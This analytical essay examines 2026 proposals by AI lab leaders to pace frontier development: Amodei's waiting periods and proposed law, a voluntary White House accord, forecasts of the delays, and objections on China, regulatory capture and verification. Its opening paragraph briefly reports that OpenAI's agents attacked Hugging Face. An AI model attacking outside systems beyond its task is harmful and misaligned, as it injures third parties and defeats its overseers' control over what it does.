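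Amodei went further on 12 September, four days after Coxon announced his resignation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he argued that developers had to slow down now, not merely acquire the means to do so later. He writes that a pause "made little sense" when people proposed one in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong, which makes extra time more valuable. Slowing down had also become more urgent because AI's growing role in building its successors had sped up progress since about the summer, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

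This is a fair argument about experiments, and it resembles Bostrom's advice to hurry at first and pause later, but it is a weaker excuse for not preparing. Inspectors, agreed rules for pausing and legal permission for rivals to coordinate don't depend on how clever the models are, and governments take years to arrange them. *Coordinated Pausing* offered a design in 2023. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities and pause some of their work whenever a model failed. Other developers would hear about it and pause related work too, and nobody would resume until adequate precautions were in place. In the simplest version, pausing would be voluntary and depend on public pressure.

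Amodei's rivals answered within hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Hassabis had agreed by that night, Parekh (2026) reported in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Musk had a business interest in supporting Amodei, since Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres. Altman later said that AI progress would still be rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be", and that pacing would be worth it, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

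### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised four layers of controls and audits, including monitoring by their own staff, independent outside audits and board oversight. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia attended the meeting, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

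*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) described the accord as "morally binding", and the White House left open the possibility of making it law. For now it creates no legal duties, as *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) pointed out. A company that skipped an audit would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, but nobody could fine it under the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

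The companies agreed on how to manage their risks but not on how fast to go, which is nearly the reverse of what Amodei had asked for. Audits might still help if the companies are in a stag hunt, since a developer that can see its rivals' precautions has less reason to fear that they are cheating. But the auditors would have to tell the rivals, or at least the government, what they found. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma instead, trust isn't enough, so a moral obligation would have to outweigh an enormous commercial prize.

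### Three proposals on one day

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all spoke up again on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. Their proposals appear in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

Amodei's was the most detailed. He wants a law with five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
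2. Government agencies, or testers they license, test the models.
3. Outside evaluators work inside every frontier company with roughly the access that employees have.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. A government agency could lengthen the wait.
5. The government can block the training or release of a model whose safeguards have not kept up with its abilities.

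Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, with each lab proving its safeguards before it crosses the next threshold. They warned that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This is a deeper worry than Amodei's. Amodei believes developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, so he mainly wants enough time to make them. If Altman and Brockman are right, extra time for alignment might not be enough, and people may have to decide how far AI should go.

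Hassabis endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Few lab leaders, if any, would disagree with that in public. But until someone defines "control", a developer could sign such a pact without changing its plans.

### What the companies have given up

Because all these statements cost little, the steps that developers have already taken are a better guide to what they are willing to do.

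| Developer | Step | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lets outside evaluators work inside the company | The pace of development; Anthropic can end the arrangement |
| Anthropic | Delays pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January | Other research, which continues |
| Anthropic | Waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on capabilities | Research with the previous model |
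| Anthropic | Moves more than 100 technical staff to safety work | The rest of the staff, who still build stronger models |
| OpenAI | Promised outside evaluators similar access | The pace of development |
| OpenAI | Paused parts of its work in August and September | Its general plans; both pauses were responses to specific dangers |
| Google, Meta, xAI | Signed the White House accord | The pace of development |

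Anthropic has done the most to slow itself without waiting for anyone else. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the staff Anthropic moved had worked on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models), the teams that advance capabilities. Amodei said he wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before training began, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He also argued that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

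Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares, which it had recently begun selling to the public, rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have liked the prospect of regulation or reacted to something else. But if they had expected the delay to make Anthropic lose the race, the price should have fallen. The delay is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than it would have been if the shares had fallen, though still better evidence than another essay would be.

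### Two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long these steps would delay dangerous capabilities. In its model, the pretraining delay postpones them by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

A six-week delay can have such a small effect because the estimate assumes that research and development continue in the meantime. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods, so the January run should start with better ones than a November run would have. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The estimate also measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worth much more than three days.

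The waiting periods would have a larger effect. The table gives Lifland's median estimates of how long they would delay two milestones, though the underlying forecasts are very uncertain.

| Waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic has adopted | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

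The first row assumes that developers keep the 14-day wait for as long as AI is speeding up its own development, but Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment. The second row assumes that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland calls this generous, and Congress is unlikely to move that fast.

A wait sets a developer back by less than its length because researchers can still use the old model. Suppose a new model would make research 10% faster. In a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken 12.7 days with the new one, so they lose about 1.3 days. If the new model would double their speed, they lose seven days. These losses add up over successive models and matter more as AI does more of the research.

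In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Their result agrees reasonably well with Lifland's but doesn't independently confirm it, because both depend on the AI Futures Project's assumptions about how quickly AI can speed up research. Nobody has yet been able to test those assumptions at the levels that matter.

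Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes a rougher calculation without those assumptions. He supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Even if all research stopped during each 14-day wait, the total delay would be 84 days. Häggström compares the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had described Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow to 50, and now thinks he should have written 85.

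These delays are much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September. His proposed law would add perhaps four months by Gould and Bostock's estimate, and Anthropic's voluntary wait about five weeks. The fifth element of his law could add much more if a government were prepared to block a model for a long time, but nobody can estimate how much without knowing how strict the government would be.

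### The objections

American officials worry mainly about China. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the White House does not want to lose its edge and that the president pushed back against a slowdown. The worry is reasonable, but how strong it is depends on how long a slowdown lasts. Amodei puts the American lead at up to 6 to 12 months. A delay of 126 days would use up about two thirds of a six-month lead and a third of a twelve-month one. If the true lead is only three or four months, the delay would erase it.

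That calculation assumes that Chinese companies would keep going at full speed, which they might not be able to do. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would slow China as well. Chinese developers train partly on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation, and could steal American algorithms or weights. Weaker American models would give them less to learn from and less to steal. How much this would slow China depends on how much of its progress is its own, and the argument weakens as Chinese labs become more capable.

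The United States may therefore be able to slow down briefly without a treaty and keep its lead, but it could not do so for long. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any lead America could have. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei's approach carries less risk of falling behind and Lifland's less risk of losing control, so much of their dispute depends on how long alignment will take.

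David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", in which large companies obtain rules that keep small ones out. Assessments and audits are fixed costs. If they came to $10 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would barely notice, but one with $10 million would go out of business. Sacks pointed in particular to the many small custom models that businesses are now building.

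A law could avoid much of this harm by covering only the most capable models, and Amodei's principles are about frontier companies. But exempting small models carries a risk, because people can download some of them and remove their safeguards. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Anthropic's business would benefit if free competitors disappeared, so lawmakers have good reason to examine closely which models Anthropic wants the law to cover.

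Other details of the plan count against the charge of capture. Companies that want regulation for their own protection usually ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to shield anyone who complies from lawsuits. Amodei asked for neither. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the law "should not protect AI companies from liability". These positions leave Anthropic open to more regulation and more lawsuits, which a law written purely for its own benefit would probably avoid.

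Some companies don't accept that a slowdown is necessary. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days before Amodei's essay appeared. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also opposed a coordinated slowdown, and ABC News reported that some tech leaders bristled at the idea that they couldn't ensure safety on their own. A slowdown might leave Nvidia with unsold chips and would make it harder for Meta to catch up, though neither fact proves Huang or Zuckerberg wrong. But Zuckerberg's view is not unanimous at Meta, whose chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July statement and warned that AI was moving faster than society might be ready for.

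Karpf accepts the need for rules but objects to who would shape them. Banks put up with supervisors on their premises because the government requires it and can impose large fines, but Anthropic's evaluators have no such power. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, given that the engineers whose work they check earn many times as much. He argues that evaluators on modest salaries would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and that matching the engineers' salaries would take money from the people who fund Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain it. Amodei now partly agrees, since the November plan would make evaluators compulsory everywhere. Karpf's question about pay would still remain unless a public body hired them.

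### Why an agreement is hard to make

Rivals who agree to hold back a product risk breaking competition law, which treats most such agreements as a way to cheat customers. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The law is an obstacle to a pact on the speed of development, but it doesn't stop each company from slowing down on its own, or from publishing what it would do if others slowed down too. Altman has said that OpenAI needn't wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. So competition law can explain why the companies have no common timetable, but not why only Anthropic seems to have adopted a waiting period.

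Even a legal agreement would fail if nobody could tell who was keeping it. Pachocki has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, which falls as a base model gets better at predicting text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as somebody choosing between two equally likely options. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models.

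A model's perplexity is easier to check than a company's written argument that the model is safe, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) explain in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* how a developer could cheat. A developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it appear weaker than it was. Pachocki himself names other difficulties, including comparing labs and accounting for progress outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think a limit on perplexity would be useful but prefer other methods, and Lifland favours caps on the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

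Checking whether another country is complying is harder still. Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require both sides to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI may improve itself, which he compares to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. But inspectors could count missile silos using satellites, which can also find a data centre but can't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a successor model.

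Models with public weights create a problem that verification can't solve, because nobody can make the people who download them observe a waiting period. The industry has not agreed on what to do about this. The AI Daily Brief noted that, days before the July statement, nearly every major technology company had signed a letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. Nvidia and Microsoft led the effort, and OpenAI joined after a short delay, but Anthropic did not sign. OpenAI supported both pacing and the free release of models within the same month. These positions are compatible only if open models stay well behind the frontier or their developers are also willing to slow down.

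### Fewer than ten people

Geoffrey Irving has worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. In an interview with Tom Reed for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, recorded on 29 June, he estimated that fewer than ten people could slow AI down if they agreed to: the lab chief executives, the leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps some people in China. He said none of the chief executives wanted to hear this argument, and that "they only want to do the non-unilateral things".

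Irving also thinks a slowdown would do less harm than people fear. If developers stopped training new models, he expects the economy would keep growing for years as people learned to use the existing ones. He admits that stronger models would do more, but he would rather have the time to work on safety. His suggestions range from defensive work that any government can do alone, through a pause of a few months when a dangerous model is close, to a treaty for a longer slowdown.

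If he is right about the numbers, the group that has failed to agree is small, but even a small group has trouble agreeing when every member has a veto. If nine people each have an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all nine agree is about 13%. If each is 95% likely to agree, it rises to 63%. Real people influence one another, which should help, and on 12 September three company heads followed Amodei within a day. But they agreed only on a direction and did not settle how much to slow down or who would check.

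The ten people are also less free than Irving's list suggests. A chief executive who stopped training for a year would have to persuade the board, investors and staff. Some staff could leave for a rival, and the board might appoint someone more willing to continue. Presidents have more freedom. In June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to Parekh, so it can stop a release when it wants to. But since September no president has wanted to slow the whole field, and no agreement among chief executives can change that.

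Irving's remark about unilateral steps is slightly out of date, since Anthropic has now taken several. Those steps are small, however, and a government would have to impose all the larger measures in Amodei's plan. Relying on government may be good judgment, because a company that slowed down a great deal on its own might simply fall behind. It also means that the leaders who call for a slowdown will not face most of its disadvantages unless the US government changes its position.

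### Do they want a way out?

People caught in a prisoner's dilemma should want somebody to impose a rule on all of them. Amodei fits this description fairly well. He wants a law that would bind his own company, has already begun to follow parts of it, and refused legal protections that a more cynical executive would have asked for. Altman fits it less well. He supports shared limits, but OpenAI tried to weaken state proposals for outside audits, which would help rivals trust one another.

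The trap doesn't fully explain what Amodei wants. Someone who raced only because of competitors would consider a universal pause desirable but impossible, whereas Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". A verified pause that included China would address his fear of authoritarian states, but he would still object because of the benefits and his belief that safe AI is possible. Altman has also made clear that pacing doesn't mean stopping. Both seem to want to keep building the technology, but more slowly than in the current race, so their belief in the benefits and in their own ability to build AI safely must account for part of what they do.

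Eleven weeks after the four public declarations of 12 September, VandeHei and Allen observed that there were no new laws and no real enforcement, and that the models were still growing more powerful. If the companies had been in a simple stag hunt, with each waiting only to learn that the others were willing to slow down, the declarations should have made a considerable difference. Perhaps the leaders did not believe one another, or perhaps each still expected to gain by going faster. Four willing companies may also never have been enough while Meta, the Chinese developers and the White House were unwilling.

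Some of the pressure for a slowdown now comes from inside the companies. VandeHei and Allen cite Madison Mills's reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this when he wrote that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule. Employees have leverage because the companies need them to build the next model, and a chief executive can't dismiss them as competitors or as outsiders who don't understand the technology.
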